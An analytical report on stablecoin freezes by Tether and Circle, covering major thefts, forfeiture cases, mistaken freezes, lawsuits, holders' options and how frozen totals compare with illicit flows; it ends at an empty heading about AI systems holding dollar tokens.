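| Theft | Amount taken | Amount frozen | What the thieves took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, February 2025 | About $1.46 billion | About $43 million, or 3% | Almost all ether |
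| Drift, April 2026 | $270–285 million | Circle drew criticism for not freezing stolen USDC | At least partly USDC at some stage |
| Bitget, September 2026 | About $350 million | About $318,000, or 0.1% | A mix that the total does not reveal |
| Binance, October 2026 | About $6.36 billion | About $2.7 billion, or 42% | Roughly half dollar tokens |

#### Bybit

The exchange Bybit lost its ether on 21 February 2025, according to TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack*. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* reports that the thieves had compromised the software Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The FBI blamed North Korea within a week. But no one could block the ether, even knowing who held it, and the thieves laundered more than $1 billion of it, according to Coin360.

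The mix of assets explains nearly everything here. If only a few percent of the money was ever in a form that anyone could freeze, issuers could not have frozen more than that, however fast they acted. Exchanges and other services may also have frozen as much of the $43 million as the issuers of dollar tokens did. The difference between Bybit's 3% and Binance's 42% is therefore very weak evidence about whether issuers had become faster.

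#### Drift

The Drift theft is harder to explain by the mix of assets. The thieves took more than $270 million according to Circle, or $285 million according to Coin360. Circle could have frozen the stolen USDC with the same function it used on the Binance thieves about seven months later, but it decided not to.

That makes Drift the best evidence that speed matters too, provided that speed includes the time an issuer takes to decide. If the issuer waits for an order and the thieves have moved everything by then, the second fraction in the rule is zero, and even a large share of freezable tokens doesn't help.

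It is less clear how much Circle could have saved. That depends on how long the USDC stayed at addresses already linked to the theft, and critics can easily overestimate that time in hindsight. Circle would also have had to trust whoever reported the addresses. Its decision in October was much easier, because the victim and the US government were both asking for the freeze.

#### Bitget

The exchange Bitget said in September 2026 that thieves had stolen roughly $350 million, according to AsiaOne. Freezes caught about $318,000, less than a thousandth of the total. This theft came between the Drift and Binance thefts, so freezes had not simply become more effective during 2026.

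The result could be that low because the thieves took mostly native coins, or because they sold their dollar tokens before anyone reacted. Without a breakdown of the loss, the Bitget theft isn't evidence for either explanation. Novaknown reports that Chainalysis linked the two crimes by tracing Binance's stolen money as it mixed with Bitget's, so much of the money evidently stayed in the thieves' hands.

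#### Mix or speed?

Novaknown is right about Bybit but goes too far if it means that the response made no difference in the Binance case. The two fractions multiply, so an effective freeze needs both freezable assets and a fast response. Tether's 37-minute response would not have helped if the stolen assets had been like Bybit's. If the issuers had waited several days for a court in the Binance case, the thieves could probably have sold most of the $2.66 billion that was frozen, though at falling prices as they looked for buyers. At $16 million a minute, they could have sold all of it in less than three hours.

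Four thefts are too few to settle how much each fraction usually matters, and these four were unusual. Investigators have blamed at least the Bybit, Drift and Binance thefts on North Korean hackers, who expect a freeze and try to move the money before it happens. The Binance theft was also easy to notice and had a well-known victim. A frozen share of 42% is probably near the upper end for thieves this quick, unless their haul contains even more dollar tokens.

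Other holders don't rush to move their tokens. When Tether froze the two addresses linked to Iran's central bank in April 2026, about 93% of the money was still there, although the bank had begun buying USDT a year earlier. That freeze came after months, yet it caught more than twice the share caught by one that came after 37 minutes. How much a freeze catches depends on how long the issuer takes compared with how soon the holder moves the tokens, and a holder who suspects nothing may not move them at all.

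## What happens to frozen tokens, and how mistaken freezes are contested

A freeze can last indefinitely, or the issuer can lift it. Tether can also burn the frozen USDT and reissue it to the authorities, and the money may then go to victims.

Tether has removed only 3.6% of the addresses it ever blacklisted from its blacklist, according to EMM Legal. Circle's current code cannot burn frozen USDC, so a court could award a government tokens that the government still could not move. Circle could get around this by paying the government in dollars and leaving the tokens frozen.

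### An Ohio fraud case from freeze to forfeiture

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint in Forfeiture* (2025) describes how a woman in Mentor, Ohio, lost her life savings of $663,352 to a crypto scam. In November 2023 she replied to a text message from an unknown number. The sender befriended her and suggested she invest in crypto. She put $250,000 into a fake trading platform and came to believe it had grown to more than $1 million. When she tried to withdraw it, the scammers demanded fees of $174,406 and then $238,946, which she paid. They then asked for $300,000 to raise her "credit score" from 85% to 100%, but she had no money left.

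The complaint concerns 8,207,578 USDT held at three Ethereum addresses in amounts of 4,340,000, 3,290,000 and 577,578. The FBI had identified 33 victims of the scheme across the country, according to *Ohio Woman Loses Life Savings in Cryptocurrency Investment Scam*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio.

| Date | Step | Days after the first freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | The woman reports the fraud to the FBI | 16 days before |
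| 21 June 2024 | Tether freezes two of the addresses | 0 |
| 25 June 2024 | Tether freezes the third | 4 |
| 21 August 2024 | A federal magistrate judge issues a seizure warrant | 61 |
| About 20 November 2024 | Tether, having burned the tokens, reissues them to a US government wallet | 152 |
| 27 February 2025 | Prosecutors ask a court for permanent ownership | 251 |

The tokens were frozen for two months before there was a seizure warrant, a fairly short wait compared with other cases. In a smaller Ohio case, Tether froze 200,000 USDT in March 2024 and a judge issued the warrant on 31 July, according to *United States Seeks to Forfeit 200,000 Tether (“USDT”) Cryptocurrency* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio). In a third case, a U.S. Department of Justice complaint dates the freeze to 25 August 2023 and the warrant to 29 July 2024, eleven months later.

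Tether took another three months to carry out the Ohio warrant. In a 2024 court filing in a different case, the U.S. Department of Justice explained why this step can be slow. Agents obtained a warrant on 25 January 2024 but could not serve it on Tether within the 14 days allowed. Tether, which is in the British Virgin Islands according to the filing, was willing to burn and reissue the tokens but had to coordinate with the agents. The tokens were already frozen, so the delay did not put the money at risk.

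Once the government has the tokens, it still needs a court to grant it ownership. In the Ohio case, prosecutors used civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property itself, so the defendants are the three amounts of USDT. The government does not have to convict anyone, but it must prove that the tokens more likely than not came from fraud or were involved in money laundering, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence."

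The laundering ground covers more than the fraud ground. If launderers mix stolen tokens with other money to hide the tokens' origin, the government can claim that money too. Prosecutors therefore do not have to match every token at an address to a particular victim. An honest person whose tokens ended up in the mixture can raise an innocent-owner defence under US law, but has to prove it.

### How the money gets back to victims

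The opinion in *United States v. Approximately 927,155.442 Usdt* (Law.co, 2026) covers the later steps of a similar case, which a federal court in Washington, D.C., finished in August 2026. Tether had frozen five addresses in December 2023 at the request of law enforcement. Prosecutors filed their complaint almost two years later, on 13 November 2025, and posted a notice on a government website for at least 30 days in early 2026. Nobody filed a claim, so the clerk recorded a default in May, and the judge ordered the forfeiture on 21 August, 32 months after the freeze.

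A few people had earlier told Tether they owned the tokens at two of the addresses, but they stopped replying when FBI investigators asked them to identify themselves. They were probably criminals or had some other reason to hide. But because nobody contested the case, the judge accepted the facts in the complaint as admitted and considered only whether they were detailed enough, which the opinion calls a "low bar". So an uncontested forfeiture is weak evidence that a freeze was correct.

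The wait also hurt a victim the freeze was supposed to help. On 7 August prosecutors filed an emergency motion because the victim was about to lose their home to foreclosure, and the government could not pay the victim until it owned the tokens. The judge ruled two weeks later.

Notifying the holder of a forfeiture is difficult when nobody knows who the holder is. In one case, according to TRM Labs' *FBI Cleveland and US Attorney’s Office for Northern District of Ohio Freeze*, the FBI sent the frozen address a blockchain transaction with a note and a link to the forfeiture papers, which anyone still checking the address would have seen.

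After forfeiture, victims usually get money through remission, a process in which they petition the Justice Department for a share. If there is too little for everyone, they are generally paid in proportion to their losses. A freeze that succeeds can still leave them far short:

| Case | Victims' losses | Money forfeited or sought | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two victims in Maine | More than $800,000 | $470,735 | Up to 59% |
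| One victim in Ashtabula, Ohio | About $340,000 | About $200,000 | About 59% |
| Two victims in Bristolville, Ohio | More than $1.6 million | $325,060 | Up to 20% |
| More than a dozen victims in the Washington case | More than $14 million | $927,155 | Less than 7% |

The Maine figures come from *Department of Justice to Return $470,735 to Victims of Cryptocurrency Investment Scheme*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maine, and the Bristolville figures come from WFMJ's *Feds aim to seize $325K from cryptocurrency scam targeting Bristolville victims*. Some of these victims may recover more through other seizures. But prosecutors publicise cases in which they found money, so a typical fraud victim probably gets back much less than the people in the table.

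Of the four cases, only the one in Maine had clearly reached the stage of repaying victims. The victims' money went to the scammers in 2022, and in March 2026 the government announced it would return what the FBI had recovered.

### Who earns the interest during a freeze

Tether and Circle keep earning interest on the dollars behind frozen tokens. Nobody can redeem those tokens, so the issuer can be sure of keeping the dollars invested until it burns the tokens or lifts the freeze.

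The earnings on reserves behind frozen tokens are modest for the issuer but can matter to a holder. At an illustrative rate of 4% a year, the reserve behind the 8.2 million USDT in the main Ohio case would have earned about $137,000 between the first freeze and the reissue. Tether would have kept nearly all of it, since it has reported a 99% profit margin, according to ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable*.

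When Tether burns frozen tokens and reissues them to the government as new USDT, it keeps earning interest on the reserve behind them until the government redeems them. If Tether burned tokens and never reissued them, it would gain much more than interest, because it would keep the dollars and owe the holders nothing. The holder or the victims would then need a legal claim against Tether to get anything back.

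Victims don't seem to receive any of the interest the reserve earns while a case is open. In the Maine case, the FBI seized 470,773 USDT and the government is returning $470,735, which is $38 less than face value.

Tether or Circle earns extra money from a freeze only if someone would otherwise have redeemed the tokens. The issuers pay holders of USDT and USDC no interest even when the tokens aren't frozen, and a holder who was free to sell might have sold to someone who kept them just as long. An innocent holder has a better complaint about losing the choice of what to do with the money, because someone who can neither sell nor redeem the tokens can't move the money into a savings account or use it to run a business.

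### Freezes that hit the wrong people

#### Circle and the 16 business wallets

On the evening of 23 March 2026, Circle blacklisted 16 Ethereum addresses at once because of the sealed New York civil case. They belonged to online casinos, currency brokers and payment processors, and AMLBot reports that at least one belonged to a licensed exchange. None of the owners was under sanctions. The businesses used the addresses as hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet to pay customers all day.

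AMLBot identified one of the frozen addresses as a bridge contract run by the DFINITY Foundation, which develops a blockchain called the Internet Computer. After the freeze, nobody could turn ckUSDC, the bridge's substitute token, back into USDC on Ethereum, although the bridge's users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Withdrawals had been failing for more than 32 hours when DFINITY's users and developers discussed the problem publicly, and were still failing on 26 March.

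AMLBot thinks the mistake probably came from software that groups addresses by the payments between them. Any business that used the bridge would have had payments to and from the contract, so the software could have mistaken the contract for one of that business's wallets. A person who looked up the address would have found it in DFINITY's public support pages. If this explanation is right, the party that sued, its blockchain expert, the court and Circle all missed something that AMLBot found in about two days.

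Circle later released some of the wallets, starting with one that belonged to the casino site Goated.com and held 130,966 USDC. Circle had unfrozen that wallet by the evening of 25 March, New York time, about two days after the freeze, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026). The blockchain investigator ZachXBT, who had drawn attention to the case, wrote that it might be the "single most incompetent freeze" he had seen in more than five years.

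ZachXBT blamed Circle for leaving its decisions to "literally any random federal judge instead of having a process". This is partly unfair, because a US company cannot ignore a court order. But Circle can check the addresses in an order and ask the judge to correct an obvious mistake before carrying it out, or at least soon afterwards. Its policy of waiting for lawful process gives holders little protection if neither the judge nor Circle checks what is at each address.

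#### Zama's confidential USDC

cUSDC, made by the encryption company Zama, is a confidential version of USDC that hides people's balances from outsiders. In May 2026, a US court ordered Circle to block the contract that held the ordinary USDC backing it, which trapped about $12.6 million.

The court may have had good reason to freeze some of that money, but the order affected every depositor. Hidden balances make this worse, because a judge who wanted to spare the other depositors would first need a reliable way to tell whose money was whose.

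#### Tether and THORChain

In October 2026 Tether froze the USDT vaults of THORChain, a network for trading coins from different blockchains, and unfroze them within hours. The vaults pool money from many users. A court would rarely withdraw an order that quickly, so Tether probably reversed its own decision.

This was the quickest of the three corrections, and it supports part of the case for letting issuers use their own judgement. A company that freezes tokens on its own authority can also decide to unfreeze them. In the other two cases, Circle was under a court order that it could not safely ignore, even after the damage was obvious.

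But publicity may matter as much as the legal basis. THORChain and DFINITY run well-known networks whose users notice immediately when withdrawals stop, and ZachXBT's posts reach journalists. If Tether mistakenly froze the translator's 800 remaining USDT, hardly anyone but her would notice.

### The lawsuits against Tether

Two Thai businessmen, Nutthawat Rukthammachalern and Natthawat Kasamvilas, are suing Tether over 42,417,785.62 USDT at ten Ethereum addresses. The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says* reports that Tether froze all ten within two and a half minutes on 30 October 2025, but that the seizure warrant is dated 19 February 2026. The men argue that Tether had no legal authority to block their tokens for the 112 days in between.

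*Thai Investors Sue Tether Over $42.4 Million USDT Freeze* (Le, 2026) reports that the investors want the tokens back, damages, and the income Tether allegedly earned on the reserve. At 4% a year, that income would be about $520,000 for the time before the warrant. The investors filed the suit in Manhattan on 31 August 2026 and refiled it the next day, and the case went to Judge Lewis Liman, according to the wallet company Cobo.

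The tokens appear to be part of the $61 million seized in the North Carolina romance-scam case, because the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of North Carolina announced that seizure five days after the date of the warrant. If the Thai investors' tokens were among them, Tether has probably already burned and reissued them, and could compensate the two men only with new tokens or its own money.

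The delay between freeze and warrant is the most important part of the case because such delays are common. It was about two months in the main Ohio case and eleven months in another. If the court rules that Tether may not freeze tokens before a judge approves, US agencies would lose their usual way of stopping money while they prepare a warrant. A narrower ruling could allow the early freeze but limit how long it may last without a judge's approval.

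Tether could point out that its terms allow it to freeze tokens when it considers this prudent, though the investors, if they bought their USDT from someone else, may reply that they never agreed to those terms. Tether could also point out that a judge later issued a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the property is connected to a crime. The warrant would help justify the freeze, but it would not prove that these two men took part in a fraud or knew about one.

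Tether might also argue that it acted for the US government and that objections should go to the government. Banks make a similar argument when they block accounts under a legal order. The argument is strong for the period after 19 February but weaker for the period before, when Tether could have refused an ordinary request unless the government had given it some other binding instruction.

The payments firm Conduit sued Tether in October 2026 over a much smaller amount, $2.76 million. A payments firm moves money for its customers, so a freeze can leave it owing them money it cannot reach, even if most of them had nothing to do with the suspicious payment.

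Riverstone's suit over the Bulgarian police request is older. *Tether Freezes $13.4M in USDT Amid Growing Legal Battle Over Stablecoin Control* seems to describe this suit in October 2025, when it reported that a Texas company had accused Tether of freezing $44.7 million without following international legal procedures. The Thai investors object that Tether acted before an American judge did, while Riverstone objects that the Bulgarian police should have gone through the formal process for legal assistance between countries.

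No US court appears to have ruled on whether an issuer must compensate a holder for a wrongful freeze. Circle's request to Congress for a safe harbour suggests that the issuers are unsure too. Until a court rules, Tether and Circle can treat their liability for a mistaken freeze as uncertain but probably small, while refusing to freeze can bring immediate criticism from police, victims and politicians.

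### What a holder can do

A holder whose tokens are frozen first has to find out who prompted the freeze, which the blockchain does not record. EMM Legal advises holders to preserve their records immediately, then work out whether Tether acted on its own suspicion, a police request or a sanctions listing. An exchange may have locked the account instead, in which case Tether has no freeze to reverse.

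| Route | What the holder needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the issuer | Proof of identity and ownership, and records of where the tokens came from and what the payments were for | The issuer may send the holder to an agency |
| Go to the agency | The same proof, and the name of the agency | The agency may suspect the holder and has little reason to hurry |
| File a claim in a forfeiture case | A formal claim by the deadline | Missing the deadline loses the right to object |
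| Sue the issuer | A court with authority over the issuer, and money for lawyers | The law on wrongful freezes is unsettled |

#### Asking the issuer

EMM Legal recommends asking Tether first, since Tether controls the list and can act faster than a court. The holder should explain the business reason for each payment and show who ultimately owns the address. Many honest holders will also need to show that they only received tokens from a suspect, directly or through intermediaries, and had no part in the crime.

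Suppose Tether froze the translator's address because a client had paid her with stolen USDT. She could send Tether her identity card, the exchange's record of her first withdrawal, her contract with the client and the translation she delivered. She could also sign a message with her private key to prove that she controls the address, but anyone who had stolen the key could do the same, so the signature wouldn't prove that the address is hers. The exchange's record is better evidence because it connects her name to the address before any dispute.

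Tether may answer that it doesn't control the decision. Its support staff sometimes tell owners to contact the lead federal agent and give them an email address, according to Sammis Law Firm's *USDT Frozen by Tether in Tron (TRC-20) Wallets*. That at least tells the holder which agency is involved. Circle has no set procedure for appealing a freeze under a civil court order, AMLBot reports, so a holder depends on Circle's goodwill or a new court instruction.

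#### Going to the agency

The agency that asked for the freeze can tell the issuer that it no longer wants it. A holder has to give the agency much the same evidence and cannot do so anonymously. The people in the Washington case gave up at this point. An innocent holder might hesitate too, since anything they tell investigators could become evidence against them, and a person in Argentina or Thailand may not want to deal with the FBI without a lawyer. If the request came from abroad, EMM Legal suggests approaching the authorities in the holder's own country at the same time.

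Holders may also wait a long time for official notice. According to Sammis Law Firm's *USSS Seizures of Cryptocurrency for Forfeiture*, the US Secret Service must notify possible claimants within 60 days of seizing crypto, but it gets Tether to blacklist addresses before it has a seizure warrant. If the 60 days start only when agents take the tokens under the warrant, a holder's tokens could be frozen for months before the agency has to notify them.

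#### Going to court

Once prosecutors file a forfeiture case, the holder can file a claim and make the government prove its allegations, but the time to do so is short. In a notice dated 2 April, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) gave recipients until 7 May, or 35 days, and warned that they would otherwise lose the right to protect their interest. They could also petition for remission, which asks the government for mercy or a share of the money without contesting the forfeiture. Someone who no longer checks the frozen address or the government's website could easily miss the deadline.

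A holder can also sue the issuer, as the Thai investors have done. EMM Legal says a holder can claim ownership of the tokens, seek an urgent court order to stop Tether from destroying ("burning") them, or seek compensation if it already has. The firm considers compensation after a burn much harder to win, and warns that the time between freeze and burn can be short. It was about five months in the main Ohio case, but Tether does not have to tell the holder when it plans to burn the tokens.

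All of this suits a company with $42 million at stake better than it suits the translator. A lawyer in New York would charge more than $800 just to read her papers. If Tether's support staff and the agency both turned her down, she would probably have to give up the money, even if she could prove it was hers.

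## How much has been frozen, and how to read the totals

Tether said in November 2026 that it had frozen more than $7 billion of USDT. Circle has frozen roughly $1 billion of USDC, most of it in one night. Both sums are small compared with estimates of the illegal money that moves in dollar tokens, and neither is evidence of how much crime the freezes prevent.

### The newest totals

| | Tether (USDT) | Circle (USDC) |
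|---|---|---|
| Total frozen so far | More than $7 billion by 12 November 2026 | About $940 million to $1.2 billion by late November 2026 |
| Frozen addresses | About 10,000 by August 2026 | 602 by April 2026 |
| Tokens in circulation, 12 November 2026 | $175.65 billion | $69.89 billion |
| Total frozen, relative to circulation | About 4% | About 1.4% to 1.7% |

The $7 billion figure comes from Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, who described it as money linked to crime in 73 countries, according to 채's *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다* (2026). The number of USDT addresses is an estimate from Bitquery's study, in which 2,912 addresses were nearly three in ten of all those frozen on Ethereum and Tron.

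Tether's total was $4.4 billion in April, so it grew by at least $2.6 billion in seven months. The Binance theft accounts for about $1.77 billion of that, and the July freeze of Iran-linked money for another $131 million. Other freezes account for the remaining $700 million or so, about $100 million a month. That is close to Tether's 2025 rate of about $105 million a month, so the new total is plausible.

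The pace of freezing can vary a lot from month to month. In the 30 days to 8 April 2026, Tether froze 962 addresses holding $228 million, according to BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper* (2026). Both figures were more than twice the monthly average for 2025.

Circle's total is a sum of figures from separate reports. The $119 million that ICIJ reported and the roughly $825 million from the night of the Binance theft add up to about $940 million. With Bloomberg's later figure of $1.1 billion for the theft, the total is about $1.2 billion.

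### How one theft changed Circle's total

Before October 2026, Circle had frozen very little. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* counted $109 million at 372 USDC addresses over three years, against $3.29 billion at 7,268 USDT addresses. Tether had frozen 30 times as much money, although USDT's supply was only about two and a half times USDC's in November 2026.

Some of that difference probably reflects the two companies' policies, since Tether often acts on police requests that Circle would have refused. But criminals also used USDT more. AMLBot found that illicit money made up a larger share of USDT's volume than of USDC's, particularly on Tron. The totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

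After the Binance theft, Circle froze about seven times as much in one night as it had in all the years before. The theft increased Circle's total by a factor of eight to ten. Tether had frozen 30 times as much as Circle before the theft, and about six or seven times as much after it.

Circle's total stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply, mostly because of the size of one theft. Circle may have become far more willing to freeze tokens, but the rise alone is not good evidence of that. If the thieves had taken ether instead of USDC, the total would still be close to $119 million.

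### Why the counts differ

Tether has its own figure, but outsiders can also count freezes because each one leaves a public record, and several have. Their totals for USDT range from $1.26 billion to more than $7 billion, mostly because each count covers different years and blockchains.

BlockSec's *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) counted one year of USDT freezes on Ethereum and Tron. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counted freezes of USDT and USDC over almost eight years, but only on Ethereum.

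| Count | Period | Blockchains | USDT | USDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether's statement | To November 2026 | All | More than $7 billion | – |
| AMLBot | 2023–2025 | Tron and others | $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses | $109 million at 372 addresses |
| BlockSec | 2025 | Ethereum and Tron | $1.26 billion at 4,163 addresses | – |
| Wu and colleagues | November 2017 to August 2025 | Ethereum | $1.41 billion at 1,990 addresses | $108 million at 123 addresses |

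#### One blockchain or several

Totals that leave out Tron are much too low. In 2025, Tron accounted for 84% of the USDT addresses that Tether froze and 68% of the money, according to BlockSec. The average frozen address held about $613,000 on Ethereum and $243,000 on Tron.

AMLBot's USDT total is more than double the $1.41 billion that Wu and colleagues found on Ethereum, but the two counts roughly agree once Tron is excluded. AMLBot attributes $1.75 billion of its total to Tron, which leaves $1.54 billion for other blockchains, presumably most of it on Ethereum.

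#### Company statements and blockchain counts

AMLBot's count is also consistent with Tether's own total. AMLBot counted $3.29 billion frozen through December 2025. The three large freezes of early 2026, in the suspected Venezuelan, Turkish and Iranian cases, add about $1.07 billion. That brings the total to about $4.36 billion, close to the $4.4 billion Tether reported in April.

This sum is closer to Tether's total than it should be, since it leaves out all freezes before 2023 and the smaller ones of early 2026. Tether may define its total more narrowly, for instance by counting only money it links to crime. Still, the company does not seem to be exaggerating much.

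#### What counts as a freeze

Issuers sometimes blacklist addresses for reasons other than a suspected crime. Tether sometimes freezes an address that somebody has sent USDT to by mistake, burns the tokens and issues replacements. BlockSec reports that when Circle stopped supporting USDC on the Flow blockchain, it froze the tokens left there.

Wu and colleagues tried to remove such cases. They started with 2,418 USDT addresses and 341 USDC addresses, then took out freezes that the issuer had later lifted, recoveries of lost tokens, shared services such as mixers, and addresses that had never held the token. This removed 18% of the USDT addresses and 64% of the USDC addresses. AMLBot's count of 372 is therefore better compared with the 341 USDC addresses before filtering than with the 123 that remained.

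Totals can also leave out frozen money. Wu and colleagues measured each balance just before the freeze took effect. That method excludes USDT that arrives later, such as the $918 million in Bitquery's study, even though it can't be moved either.

### The missing billion in USDC

*StableAML* puts the frozen total at more than $4 billion for USDT and more than $1 billion for USDC, citing *Are crypto anti-money laundering policies effective?* (2025), by Griffin, Mei and Wang, for both. The USDT figure is only moderately above AMLBot's, but the USDC figure is about ten times what AMLBot, Wu and colleagues and ICIJ found.

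The Binance theft cannot explain the gap, because the paper by Griffin and colleagues appeared the year before the theft. Freezes from before 2023, which AMLBot leaves out, cannot explain it either, since Wu and colleagues went back to 2017 and still found only $108 million on Ethereum. Freezes on other blockchains could account for some of the gap, but to close it they would have to be more than eight times as large as those on Ethereum.

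A different definition could produce a gap this big. If a study adds up all the USDC that ever passed through the frozen addresses, a busy address with $50,000 left in it might count for several million. Including the balances of shared services would also raise the total. *StableAML* may also have described the figure too loosely. None of these explanations is confirmed.

Three separate counts of the money Circle froze before October 2026 come close to $110 million to $120 million, so that range is better supported than the older claim of about $1 billion. Circle's total has since reached about $1 billion, but only because of the Binance theft, and the older claim did not refer to that money.

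### What the frozen addresses held

A small share of addresses holds most of the frozen money. Of the 4,163 USDT addresses that Tether froze in 2025, 275 held more than $1 million each, and together they held about 75% of the total. Only 18 held more than $10 million.

About 1,400 of the frozen addresses, or a third, had a balance of zero. BlockSec does not say when it measured the balances, so Tether may have already emptied some of these addresses by burning the tokens. Most of the remaining addresses held less than $100,000.

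On Ethereum, Wu and colleagues found that at least 7.3% of frozen USDT addresses and 18.7% of frozen USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect.

Freezing an empty address can still be useful, because it stops a criminal from using the address again and traps any USDT that arrives later. It adds one to the address count, just as a $10 million freeze does, but nothing to the dollar total. Tether could therefore double its number of frozen addresses in a year without freezing any more money. The dollar total has the opposite weakness, because one address with a large balance can outweigh thousands of small ones that belonged to people who defrauded ordinary victims.

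### Why most freezes match no public sanctions listing

More than 94% of the freezes that Wu and colleagues examined had no matching entry on OFAC's public list. The paper's detailed counts imply a share of about 98% for USDT and USDC combined, because OFAC had listed 26 of the 1,990 USDT addresses and 15 of the 123 USDC addresses.

Of the frozen addresses, 12% for USDC and just over 1% for USDT had a listing. This fits the companies' policies, because Circle has relied more on formal legal grounds than Tether. The number of USDC addresses is small, though.

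Tether and Circle did not necessarily initiate the unmatched freezes, though Wu and colleagues call them "issuer-driven". The companies may have been responding to police requests, foreign sanctions or sealed court orders, which do not appear on OFAC's list. In the North Carolina romance-scam case, for example, the addresses belonged to suspected fraudsters who were not under sanctions.

Wu and colleagues found other clues about some of the unmatched addresses. Public court records mentioned 139 of them, and another 461 showed activity typical of phishing, a scam that tricks people into sending money to the wrong place. The researchers found no public explanation for the remaining addresses, about 1,470, or 70%.

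Many of these freezes may have been justified, but an outsider cannot check, and the totals include mistaken freezes. The money in the 10 addresses of the two Thai businessmen who are suing Tether would count in full toward Tether's $7 billion total, whatever the court decides.

### How much is still frozen

All these totals are gross. They include every freeze, even of tokens the issuer has since released or burned, so the amount frozen today is smaller.

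Tether burned about $698 million, or 55%, of the $1.26 billion it froze in 2025. It normally reissues what it burns, so most of this money has probably moved toward its owners or a government.

Releases are rarer. EMM Legal's figure of 3.6% is a share of addresses, not of money, and a single large release could change the dollar total substantially.

Circle seems to lift a larger share of its freezes than Tether does. Wu and colleagues removed 102 of the 341 USDC addresses when they filtered out lifted freezes. The other filter at that stage applied only to USDT, so Circle had apparently unfrozen about 30% of the addresses it had frozen on Ethereum. Wu and colleagues note that lifted freezes are often tests, false alarms or problems the holder resolved, so 30% is not the share of addresses that Circle froze wrongly.

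There is no published figure for how much USDT is frozen today, but it can be roughly estimated. If Tether burned 55% of everything it froze before the Binance theft, as it did with the 2025 freezes, and has not burned or released any of the Binance money, about $4.1 billion of the $7 billion would still be frozen. That is a little over 2% of all USDT, compared with 4% for the gross total.

For USDC the gross and current totals should be closer, because only a release can reduce the amount.

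### Frozen money and illicit volume

Illegal crypto flows reached an estimated $158 billion in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total, according to *The Money Laundering Surge* (Corwell, 2026), an article for the consultancy Kroll. Stablecoins make up about 84% of illegal crypto volume, according to an estimate that BlockEden.xyz attributes to the Financial Action Task Force. Multiplying the two gives about $133 billion in illegal stablecoin flows for 2025. Tether froze $1.26 billion of USDT that year, just under 1% of this amount. Even the $7 billion it has frozen over its whole history is only about 5% of this one-year total.

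The comparison has several problems, and they do not all point the same way.

- Volume can count the same money more than once. If a launderer moves $1 million through five addresses, an estimate of volume may record up to $5 million, while a freeze at the last address counts as $1 million. BlockSec acknowledges that its own estimates may include some double counting.
- Some of the money was never in USDT or USDC. BlockSec attributes about $70 billion of 2025 volume to A7A5, a token tied to the Russian rouble that neither Tether nor Circle can freeze. If the $158 billion includes a similar amount, the frozen share of the rest was about 2%.
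- Estimates leave out crimes that nobody has found. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, puts illicit volume in 2024 at $51.3 billion in BIS's *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets*. It warns that this is probably too low, because it covers only known illicit addresses and omits proceeds from crimes such as drug trafficking.

Double counting and A7A5 make the frozen share look too small, while undiscovered crime makes it look too large. A figure of 1% or 2% could easily be several times too high or too low. But Tether and Circle would have to freeze many times more than they do now to come close to half the illegal money.

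The number of freezes is also small compared with the number of suspicious addresses. *StableAML* identified 363,887 malicious or suspicious addresses among those that used USDT or USDC on Ethereum up to August 2025. Over nearly the same period, Wu and colleagues found 2,759 freezes before filtering, fewer than one for every hundred suspicious addresses. Many of those addresses probably held little or nothing, and some must have been innocent, so it would be unreasonable to expect the issuers to freeze them all.

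Stablecoins' 84% share of crypto crime mostly reflects how widely they are used. They made up a record 75% of all crypto trading in the first quarter of 2026, according to the economics blog Money and Banking. Criminals use them somewhat more than other people do.

### Why a large total does not prove deterrence

Suppose thieves steal $100 million of USDT in one year and Tether freezes $10 million of it. The next year they steal $300 million and Tether freezes $20 million. Tether can truthfully announce that it froze twice as much, but the share it froze has fallen from 10% to less than 7%, and the thieves kept $280 million instead of $90 million.

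A total can grow because Tether responds better, because there is more crime, or because more USDT is in circulation. It can also grow because an issuer accepts weaker evidence. If the threat of a freeze deterred every criminal, Tether's total would stop growing.

In the T3 unit's publicity, the amount frozen is easily confused with the effect on illicit activity. TRON DAO's *$450 Million Frozen And Counting* credits the unit with "a reduction in illicit activity" but also reports that illicit crypto flows had reached a record $158 billion. Both could be true if flows would have been even higher without T3, but the $450 million is not evidence that they would have been.

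The record doesn't prove that freezes failed, either. BlockSec attributes part of the 2025 increase to new sanctions on groups such as Huione, a Cambodian network whose existing business then counted as illicit. New sanctions can therefore raise the estimate of crime even if the underlying activity hasn't grown.

Better evidence would come from what criminals do after enforcement begins. Research led by John Griffin found that sanctions on crypto services slowed illicit activity considerably, according to DL News' *Market structure bill risks creating an ‘illicit finance superhighway’ for DeFi*. *StableAML* summarises the findings less optimistically, saying that illicit use of mixers fell but criminals moved to other services. That is a real effect, since moving takes time and money, but some of the crime continued. The research covers sanctions as well as freezes, so we can't tell from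 it how much freezes achieve alone.

Bloomberg Government's *Stablecoin Oversight Poses Challenges as Digital Currency Grows* describes professional launderers who expect freezes and plan around them. For them, a freeze is a business cost. The Binance thieves accepted a 12% loss on some of their dollar tokens to avoid a freeze, which suggests that the threat can cost thieves money without preventing the theft.

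Other criminals have hardly changed their habits. 채 reports that TRM Labs found that 34 casinos around Sihanoukville, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds, received $1.07 billion in crypto between 1 January and 7 September 2026. Of this, 99.9% was USDT on Tron, the blockchain where Tether freezes the most addresses. About $687 million went to casinos connected to a network under US sanctions. TRM attributes USDT's popularity there to low fees and the ease of trading it in large amounts, which evidently mattered more to the casinos' customers than the risk of a freeze.

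## How AI systems come to hold dollar tokens

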